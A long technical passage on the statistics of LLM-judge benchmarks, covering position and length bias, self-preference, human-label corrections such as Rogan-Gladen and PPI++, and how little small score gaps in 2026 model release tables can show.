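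The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a single set of 30 answers. It does not necessarily conflict with the tiny bias that Norman and colleagues found in Opus 4.6, because their judges could declare a tie, while Xu and colleagues recorded only which answer won. A judge that has to choose between equally good answers may choose based on their position.

Yagubyan reports the opposite preference for GPT-4o-mini. Answer A won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, which he interprets as a bias towards the first position. But he shuffled the order between repeats, and on eight questions GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times. If "A" meant whichever answer came first, the judge would have had to pick the same position every time on those eight questions, whichever answer was there. "A" more likely refers to a particular answer, in which case the result may only show that the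 judge preferred one model's writing.

### When a position advantage cancels

In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often against the baseline when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25 points.

In the running example, models A and B beat the baseline on 62% and 59% of prompts. Suppose these are averages over both answer orders. If a benchmark always shows the baseline first and both models lose half of the 8.6 points, they score 57.7% and 54.7%, still 3 points apart. Ayyagari used this fixed order throughout his main experiment, so a constant position bias would have changed his win rates but not the gaps between models.

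A fixed answer order shifts the gap between two models by half the difference between their position advantages. If A's advantage were 15.9 points, one standard deviation above average, A would score about 54.1% in second position and B would score 54.7%, which would reverse their ranking. With Anand's figures, the shift would typically be about 5 points for two randomly chosen systems, more than twice the standard error of 2.2 points in the running example.

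This may greatly overstate the problem, because Anand had complete data for only about 20 prompts. If each of his four judges changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs, chance alone would make the measured advantages vary by about 5 points. If the judges tended to change their verdicts on the same pairs, with a correlation of 0.5, that would rise to about 8 points. The spread of 7.3 points could therefore be mostly sampling error. The average advantage of 8.6 points is better supported because it combines all the systems.

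The effect of answer order should still vary somewhat between models, because a model that wins nearly every comparison has few close calls for order to decide. But two models with similar win rates often have similar numbers of close calls, so most of the bias should cancel between them.

When the judge compares A and B directly and A always comes first, the position effect doesn't cancel out and counts entirely in favour of one model.

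### Both orders, random order and ties

Judging each pair in both orders can separate the judge's preference from the effect of position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows this using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Suppose an answer wins 70% of the time in first position and 50% in second, which gives log-odds of 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, is equivalent to a 60% chance of winning with no position effect. Half their difference, also 0.42, is the effect of position. With only the first order, the 70% could come from a better answer, a strong position effect or both.

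The calculation assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each order. A benchmark can treat its models equally without this assumption by judging each prompt in both orders and averaging the two verdicts, so that each model appears equally often in each position. But averaging doesn't recover the information lost when position decides the verdict. Each answer then gets half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gaps between models.

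Random order, which AlpacaEval uses, also removes the bias on average and needs only one verdict per pair, but it adds random error. If order decides the verdict on 10% of pairs, judging both orders would narrow the interval in the running example from ±4.3 to about ±3.8 points. Using the extra judge calls on 500 new prompts in random order would narrow it to ±3.0. Random order is therefore better when new prompts are easy to get. Judging both orders makes more sense when prompts are scarce or when researchers need to measure the judge's bias.

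Some benchmarks count a pair of answers as a tie if the winner changes with the order. For an ordinary win rate, this gives the same result as averaging the two orders, because one win and one loss average to half a win. But when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it three-quarters of a win, while the tie rule may give it only half.

Arena-Hard's triple weight for strong preferences also breaks the equivalence, because an answer that wins strongly in one order and loses slightly in the other still comes out ahead. Dropping the inconsistent pairs is worse than either method, because it exaggerates the lead on the remaining pairs.

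### Two ways to measure length bias

Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. All 21 judges had correlations below 0.011, which suggests that length had almost no influence. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, one of those 21 judges, chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content 100% of the time.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues built their answers from true and false statements and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then lengthened some answers by adding authoritative-sounding clauses with no new content. When they added obvious filler instead, GPT-4o-mini penalised it. A judge that rewards elaboration and penalises filler could show little overall correlation with length, especially on MT-Bench,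 where the answers also differ widely in quality.

Even so, the correlations reported by Norman and colleagues are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02. Good answers also tend to be longer, so even an unbiased judge should favour length a little. One possible explanation is that the analysis combined the two orders incorrectly. If it swapped the verdicts but not the lengths, the correlations from the two orders would cancel.

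Anand found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between length and score on prompts from the three older benchmarks, where length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. His figures don't show how much of this was bias, because the longer answers may have been better. On his own prompts, many of which specified a length or format, the correlation was close to zero. Specifying the length in the prompt is therefore one way to reduce the problem, although it changes the task.

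### How much length bias is left in current judges

Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each judge favoured elaboration. The table gives their coefficients as the chance that an elaborate answer beats a plain one of equal quality. The last column shows how many of the five best of the 30 answers were also in the judge's top five.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Elaborate answer wins | Best answers found |
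|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 73% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 61% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 38% | 93% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that length bias is strong in cheap judges and mostly negligible in frontier ones. That is reasonable for picking out the best answers in their test, which contained no false statements and clearly stood out from the rest. Comparing two similar models is harder. If one model always elaborated and the other never did, GPT-5.1's small length bias would move the win rate between two otherwise equal models about 3 points away from 50%, which is as large as the gap in the running example.

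The percentages are rough. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient implies that it would choose the elaborate answer 73% of the time, but it did so every time in the direct test. The coefficients also depend on an assumption about quality that cannot be tested from the verdicts.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as counting wins.

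### How AlpacaEval adjusts for length

A judge's length preference cancels out if two models write answers of similar length, but a change of prompt alone can make their lengths differ. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own normal answers, its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Some of this difference may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

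AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a win as

quality + φ × tanh(d/s) + prompt difficulty.

Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so very long answers gain little from further length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The prompt term accounts for the baseline handling some prompts better than others.

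After fitting the regression, AlpacaEval sets d to zero and averages the predicted win rates over all prompts. Suppose a model has a quality term of 0.2 and a φ of 0.6, and every answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(−1), or −0.46. Without the prompt term, the predicted win rate is 44% at the actual length and 55% at equal length.

The adjustment makes scores less sensitive to verbosity. GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

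Adjusting for answer length can also change which of two close models ranks first. Mixtral 8x7B leads Claude 2.1 by 18.3% to 15.7% in raw win rate, but trails by 23.7% to 25.3% after the adjustment. Chance could explain both gaps. The interval for an adjusted gap should also include the uncertainty in the length coefficient φ, for example by refitting the regression on each bootstrap sample.

### Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from length

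Xu and colleagues proved that some corrections for length have no support in the data. They considered a model in which every answer has its own quality, θ. When a judge compares answers a and b, the log-odds that a wins are

θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ,

where x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position.

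Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged, because the changes cancel in every comparison. For example, if an elaborate answer beats a plain one with log-odds of 1 and there is no position effect, the elaborate answer may be better by 1 with an unbiased judge (c = 0), the two may be equally good with c = 1, or the plain answer may be better by 1 with c = 2. Comparisons with other answers don't help, because each new answer adds another unknown quality. The position effect κ doesn't have this problem, because the judge can compare the same pair in both orders.

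To confirm the result, Xu and colleagues fitted the model to 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c did not change how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software can still report a value for c, but only by adding an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated.

The correction helps when that assumption is roughly true. In simulations, it became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. On news summaries from SummEval, where human raters gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

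One solution is to write each answer in both a plain and an elaborate version and assume that the two are equally good. Quality then cancels out, so the judge's choices between the versions measure c directly. Another is to apply the correction only if it doesn't reduce the judge's agreement with a few trusted labels. With at least ten labelled pairs, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials at each sample size, but a useful correction passed in only 34% of trials with ten labels and 59% with 40.

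### Whether the proof applies to AlpacaEval

The proof doesn't apply directly to AlpacaEval. The regression gives each model one quality term for all 805 prompts, but the length of the model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, so the quality term cannot absorb the effect of length. The regression can therefore estimate φ from whether a model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are relatively long.

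But this adjustment assumes that a model's longer answers are not also its better ones once prompt difficulty is taken into account. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons when its answer is longer than the baseline's and 50% when the lengths are equal, with half of the prompts in each group. Its raw win rate is 60%. If the two groups are equally difficult, the length-controlled figure will be close to 50%. The same verdicts could have two explanations. If the judge simply likes long answers, the length-controlled figure is correct. If the longer answers won because they were more complete, the correct figure is 60%, and the adjustment has removed a real advantage.

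If the regression gave every answer its own quality term, it would not need the assumption, but the proof would then apply in full and φ could take any value. AlpacaEval can estimate φ because its regression is simpler, and we cannot tell from the verdicts whether that simplification is justified.

A developer could exploit this weakness by cutting answers short on the prompts a model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the adjusted score. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length.

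### A ranking that depends on the length adjustment

Ayyagari's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Qwen3-235B shows how much the adjustment can matter. On AlpacaEval, Opus's answers averaged 1,471 characters and Qwen's averaged 2,577. All three judges gave Qwen the higher raw win rate in every run, so re-running the judge or switching to another of the three would not have raised doubts about the ranking.

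Ayyagari then adjusted for length in two ways. In one, he kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. In the other, he fitted a logistic regression for each model and set the length difference to zero. The winner now depended on the judge and the method. On the prompts with answers of similar length, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both preferred Opus.

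This doesn't prove that Opus is better. Prompts that lead to answers of similar length may be unusual, and the two models may be scored on different prompts because the rule applies to each model separately. The regression has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's. The raw lead depends on how much credit length deserves, which depends partly on what users want.

Ayyagari was also surprised that Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B under all three judges. Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers, but length did not explain its lead, which remained after both adjustments. It is useful to report raw and adjusted scores together, because if they agree on the winner, length is unlikely to explain the lead.

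### Self-preference

A judge may give its own model family high scores because those answers are better, so measuring self-preference requires a separate estimate of quality, such as the scores from other judges. Suppose a judge gives its own family's model 4.2 and a rival 4.0, while the other judges give both models 4.0. The extra 0.2 points would count as self-preference. A judge that is lenient with every model would not show this gap.

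Anand's analysis of model-by-judge variance uses the same principle. He found that self-preference explained between 0.8% and 4.8% of that variance, so it is a minor cause of disagreement between judges overall. But it affects only some comparisons and could still matter in those. At 4.8% of the MT-Bench variance, judges would favor models from their own family by an average of about 0.07 points on the 0-to-5 scale if half of all model-judge pairs shared a family, and by about 0.12 points if a tenth did. The median published gain on MT-Bench was 0.17.

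This method treats the average judge as the standard of quality. It cannot detect a preference that all the judges share, and it counts a judge as biased if it correctly rewards a strength that the others do not. An answer key avoids both problems. Fiedler's biology test had an answer key, and in that test Gemma 4 31B did not favour its own family's model. This result covers only one judge and one kind of task, but it shows that self-preference is not universal.

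Self-preference should largely cancel when both models come from the judge's family, or when neither does. Papers on training methods often compare two versions of the same open model under an OpenAI judge, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the gains they report. It also matters less when only the baseline shares the judge's family, as with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, because any preference for the baseline lowers both models' scores by similar amounts. The risk is greatest when only one of the two models being compared comes from the judge's family.

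Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparison may show self-preference, because the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The three Claude judges preferred Qwen, and bias toward their own model family would not explain this because neither contestant was a Claude model.

The three-to-one vote is weaker evidence than it looks because the Claude judges come from the same family and may share a preference for Qwen's style. The unfinished answers on Arena-Hard may also have affected the verdicts. On AlpacaEval, which had few unfinished answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Qwen above Claude Opus 4.5, so any preference for their own family was too weak to outweigh whatever led them to favor Qwen's longer answers.

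To test whether self-preference explains the Gemini result, researchers would have to generate complete answers and add judges from families other than Google's and Anthropic's. If those judges also preferred Qwen, self-preference would be more likely to explain Gemini's verdict, but only an independent measure of quality could show which model's answers were better.

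## Whether human labels can correct a judged comparison

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by hand-labeling a small random sample of the answers it judged, called the calibration set, and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. They then use the differences to correct the judge's average over a much larger sample. The two main ways to make this correction need different labels to compare two models.

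### Correcting with the judge's error rates

As shown earlier, a judge reports a pass rate p equal to t × J + (1 − q0), where t is the true pass rate. Solving for t gives

t = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The estimator's denominator is J.

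In the earlier example, the judge passed two equally good models 72% and 75% of the time because it missed more of the second model's mistakes. With each model's own error rates, the corrected rates are

(0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.42/0.6 = 70% and

(0.75 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.35/0.5 = 70%,

so the false gap disappears.

In practice, q0 and q1 are estimates from the calibration set, and their errors carry over into the result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

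[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²,

where n is the number of judged answers and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Because the variance grows as 1/J², halving J quadruples it even if nothing else changes.

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of the first model's answers, and people label another 200 as a calibration set, rating 140 good and 60 bad. The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.8 points, while the average of the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 3.2 points. Unlimited judge verdicts would lower the corrected rate's standard error only to 4.2 points, because most of the error comes from the calibration set.

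Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its J must be at least 0.71 (85% accuracy on each), even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

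They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. It assumes a judge with q0 = 0.7 and a judged rate of 30%, which is the rate that judge would report for a model with no good answers. The interval is narrow partly because it is cut off at zero. At a judged rate of 72%, their variance formula implies that the same width would take about 540 labels, compared with about 320 if people labelled the answers directly.

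### Correcting the human average

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined the method by adding a weight, λ. The estimate is

human average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the calibration set).

Suppose people pass 68% of the 200 labelled answers, and the judge passes 69% of those answers and 72% of the other 1,000. The labelled answers therefore seem slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should be higher than 68%. With a λ of 0.52, it is 68 + 0.52 × (72 − 69), or 69.6%.

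The method stays valid with a bad judge because both of the judge's averages come from random samples of the same model's answers. If the judge is too lenient, it raises both averages by the same amount on average, so the expected difference between them is zero. Multiplying that difference by λ therefore adds no bias, whatever the judge's errors, provided λ is fixed in advance or estimated from enough data.

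The quality of the judge affects only how much precision it adds. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight for pass-or-fail verdicts as

λ = n/(n + m) × J × t(1 − t)/(p(1 − p)),

where m is the number of labels. As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human average. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers. The weaker judge passes 75% of good answers and fails 55% of bad ones.

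| Estimate of a true rate of 70% | Standard error, J = 0.6 | Standard error, J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.4 points, bias of +2 | 1.5 points, bias of −4 |
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.8 points | 11.8 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They then tested both methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the calibration set. In three of the six combinations of rival and judge, the 90% interval around the judge's raw win rate never contained the human win rate in 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide,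 compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

But 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which is too low to reduce the number of human labels needed. PPI++ avoided the judges' bias in this test, but using only the human votes would have avoided it too.

### One calibration set for two models

Labelling answers from every new model is expensive, so developers may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If the same error rates are used for both models, the Rogan-Gladen corrected gap is the judged gap divided by J. Since J is normally positive and below 1, the correction widens the gap and keeps the same model ahead, even when the judge has put the wrong one ahead.

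In the example with judged rates of 72% and 75%, the two models are equally good. Correcting both rates with the first model's J of 0.6 widens the gap between them from 3 points to 5.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. He held J at 0.3 for the weaker model and gradually raised it for the better one. Once the two values of J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw verdicts were, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. For example, suppose the true rates are 70% and 75%, and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers from each model. With J at 0.3 and 0.6, it would pass 56% of the first model's answers and 65% of the second's. Dividing that 9-point gap by the first model's J gives 30 points, when the true gap is 5. PPI++ with labels for both models stayed close to the true gap throughout the simulation.

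His MMLU-Pro test shows the same failure on real answers. He calibrated on a random third of the questions. For the shared correction, he treated Qwen 2.5 7B as an existing model with labels, took error rates from it, and applied them to Gemma 3 12B. The other two corrections in the table use labels for both models. Gaps are Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True gap | Judged gap | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
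|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

In biology with Mistral Large, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (95% interval −49 to −19), when it was actually 5 points ahead. Using separate error rates gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from −64 to +53, because dividing by a J of 0.09 magnifies every error in the calibration set.

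In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but overestimated its size, and its intervals excluded the true gap under both judges. This may be due to chance in how the questions were split. At such a low J, the method relies almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions, while Fiedler measured the true gap on the other two-thirds. Both judges used the same split, so the two misses are not independent evidence against the method.

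Across all four subjects and both judges, the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap in six of eight comparisons, and the shared Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it in two. All six of those PPI++ intervals also included zero, so none showed which model was better.

### Two checks before trusting a correction

Fiedler proposes reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, each with a confidence interval. A low J means that any corrected estimate may be unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the correction should not use the same error rates for both models. Both checks would have flagged the biology comparison, where the difference was about −0.3 under each judge and neither interval was close to including zero.

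The maths comparison passed the second check because the interval for the difference in J included zero under both judges. But the shared correction still put Qwen significantly ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in J near zero as necessary but not sufficient for relying on the shared correction.

J depends on the sum of the judge's two error rates, so opposite differences between models can cancel. Suppose a judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 on one model, and 0.8 for both rates on the other. J is 0.6 for both models. If both truly pass 70% of the time, the judge would pass the first 72% of the time and the second 62%, and the shared correction would widen that false 10-point gap to almost 17 points. Comparing q0 and q1 separately would reveal the problem.

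The checks require human labels for both models, which offsets much of the labeling that a shared calibration set saves. The set reduces labeling later if the error rates prove stable and researchers test more similar models with the same judge.

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage when error rates are stable. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased even if the calibration and test sets contain different shares of good answers, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. Using PPI++ with another model's labels also assumes stable error rates, because Fiedler proves that λ must then equal 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

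*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers the case where a new model has no human labels. It uses human and judged comparisons of older models to estimate how each judge's verdicts differ from people's, depending on features such as an answer's length and formatting. This is less rigid than assuming equal error rates, but a judge may still be biased toward a new model in a way that it wasn't toward any of the older ones.

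### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much any such correction can gain. Let R² be the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on a model's answers. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1/(1 − R²)

times their number. For pass-or-fail scores, PPI++ reaches this limit, so a cleverer estimator using the same labels and verdicts would not help.

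Their main theorem limits R² to at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are good. The judge can then reduce the number of labels a test needs by at most half, for example from 1,000 to 500.

A rule that passes every answer provides no information, yet its agreement with the true labels equals the model's pass rate. A judge that meets the theorem's condition agrees with the labels no more often than this rule does. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the judge is 90% accurate on the model's good and bad answers alike, R² is 0.39 and 100 labels are worth at most 164.

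This matters most for frontier models, because the strongest judge available is often no stronger than the model it grades. The theorem applies directly when both do the same task, such as answering multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model is right half the time and the judge correctly identifies 95% of both good and bad answers, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts could be as informative as about 530 human labels alone.

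The main theorem also doesn't cover a direct comparison of two similar models, because the win rate is near 50% and most judges agree with people more often than that, but the general limit still applies. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences on Arena data. If its errors favoured neither side, R² for an evenly matched pair would be about 0.13, and adding its judgments to 100 human votes would be at most as informative as having 116 human votes. To make 100 votes as informative as 200, the judge would have to agree with people about 85% of the time.

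In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail verdicts gave a gain of less than a factor of two on MMLU and MT-Bench, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a verdict raised the gain somewhat, but it exceeded two only for models weaker than the judge. Newer judges will have a higher R² on old tasks, but the theorem's condition is likely to hold again on tasks that are hard for the newest models.

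### Small calibration sets

The formulas above assume enough labels for the normal approximation to hold. Arawjo built the software package evalstats for smaller tests. It does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels per model, and he recommends at least 30. A λ estimated from so few labels is unreliable, so evalstats adjusts it towards a more stable value.

He estimates what the judge adds with

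effective labels = m/(1 − R²(1 − m/N)),

where N is the total number of judged answers, including the m labelled ones. With 30 labels, 300 judged answers and an R² of 0.4, the result is 47, a gain of only 17 labels. Below an R² of about 0.2, he advises discarding the judge's scores and analysing the labels alone.

The correction can still prevent a false finding at this size. Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave to each of 860 essays, written on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays and found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002), even though their weighted kappa with the raters was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300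 random choices of essays to label, it gave a false positive 5.0% of the time, the intended rate.

Labels used to adjust the judge's instructions must be kept out of the calibration set, or that set will understate the judge's errors. In a paired comparison, people must also label both models' answers to the same prompts. If the judge and humans agree on every answer in a small calibration set of, say, 30, the correction treats the judge as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary disagreements in opposite directions.

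#### Testing against a fixed limit

Some decisions depend on whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the failure rate the judge would report, then makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the judge catches 70% of failures but also flags 10% of good answers. A model at the limit would have a judged failure rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70%, or 16%. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, ten of them failures, the formula gives a passing mark of 10.7%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 1%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the mark would be 15.4%, or a true rate of 9%. With the 100 human labels alone, a model could pass with five failures, so adding the judge makes the test harder to pass in this example.

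Having to estimate the error rates causes a loss that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". In their experiments, prediction-powered tests usually detected acceptable models more often than their own method did, but no practical method matched a test with known error rates. Their method's guarantee against passing a bad model also relies on a normal approximation, and ten labelled failures are few for that.

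### How many labels a 3-point gap needs

In the running example, detecting a true 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 2,080 prompts. If the claim is about human preferences and people do all the judging, each prompt needs two labels, one per model. The table uses Arawjo's formula to show how much an LLM judge reduces the human labeling needed when it marks 10,000 prompts in total.

| R² between human and judged differences | Prompts to label | Human labels |
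|---|---|---|
| No judge | 2,080 | 4,160 |
| 0.2 | 1,740 | 3,470 |
| 0.4 | 1,360 | 2,720 |
| 0.5 | 1,160 | 2,320 |

Fiedler's maths results suggest similar numbers. With 430 labelled questions per model, the PPI++ interval was about ±4.2 points. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power requires an interval of about ±2.1 points, and halving the interval would take four times as many labelled questions, or about 1,720 per model.

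Human labels therefore can't make up for too few prompts. Even if people labelled every answer to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the interval in the running example would still be ±4.3 points.

The R² in the table is for the prompt-by-prompt difference between the models, and it is usually lower than the R² for a single model's score. Pairing cancels much of the variation in quality that the models share, but it doesn't cancel the judge's independent mistakes. A judge with 85% accuracy on both good and bad answers has an R² of about 0.48 for model A's score. If its mistakes on the two models are independent, its R² for the difference is about 0.31. For two near-identical models whose results have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.08. Comparing such a pair takes only about 420 prompts, but people have to label nearly all of them.

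Researchers ranking many models can use fewer human labels by concentrating on the uncertain pairs. The choice of pairs then depends on earlier votes, which can invalidate confidence intervals computed with ordinary formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to allow for this dependence.

### When the human labels are wrong

Both corrections treat human labels as the truth. Suppose the judge is perfect and reports the two models' true pass rates of 70% and 65%, but the human labellers get 10% of answers wrong at random. The labellers would pass 66% of the first model's answers and 62% of the second's. Either correction, with separate labels for each model, would replace the judge's correct rates with these and shrink the gap from 5 points to 4. Human labellers also have a J, which is 0.8 in this example. Detecting the smaller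 gap takes over 50% more labels than detecting the true one.

Errors of this size are realistic. Two people who each made random errors on 10% of comparisons would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% agreement between humans that the original MT-Bench study found with ties excluded. Some of the disagreement between humans will reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

Arawjo notes that prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be chosen at random, but the labels can contain errors. The method estimates what the human raters would have said about all the answers, which is a reasonable target if the claim is about the preferences of people like them. If the claim is about correctness, Dorner and colleagues note that poorly instructed crowdworkers are themselves biased judges, whose verdicts need correcting against expert labels. Using several raters per answer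 reduces random mistakes but not shared preferences, so if the raters favour longer answers, the corrected gap between the models will still be biased towards the one that writes longer answers.

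## What small gaps in model releases can and cannot show

AI companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores with each new model, and some of those scores come from an LLM judge. In four releases from July to October 2026, the closest judged comparisons were 2.5 and 3.1 points apart on percentage scales and 9 and 4 points apart on an Elo scale. The correlation between the two models' results largely determines whether such gaps show even which model the judges preferred, and none of the announcements includes that correlation.

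### What four releases disclose

Two of the gaps come from HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations with clinicians. According to Artificial Analysis, a reply earns points for the rubric items it meets and loses points for listed faults, and its score is the total as a percentage of the positive points available. Long replies can cover more items, so the length-adjusted score subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below.

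OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model a length-adjusted score of 63.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a raw score of 73.4%, compared with 70.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

The other two gaps come from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis. In November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, 9 points above Meta's Muse Wonder Full. It also rated the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1746, 4 points above Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

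| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Test | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Professional | GDPval-AA v2.1 | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | one of a panel of three | one of a panel of three |
| Prompts | 525 | 525 | 220 | 220 |
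| Scoring | rubric, length-adjusted | rubric, raw | pairwise, Elo | pairwise, Elo |
| Answer order | does not apply | does not apply | random | random |
| Runs per prompt | not stated | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% interval | none | drawn in a chart, not stated in the text | ±26 | ±21 |
| Nearest rival or predecessor | 2.5 over Fable 5, 2.9 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 over Mythos 5 | 9 over Muse Wonder Full | 4 over Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) |

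OpenAI discloses the least. Its announcement doesn't give the number of runs, the judge's reasoning effort, or how widely the scores varied from prompt to prompt. It names GPT-5.4 as the judge only in a footnote about the Claude models, though OpenAI presumably used the same judge for its own models.

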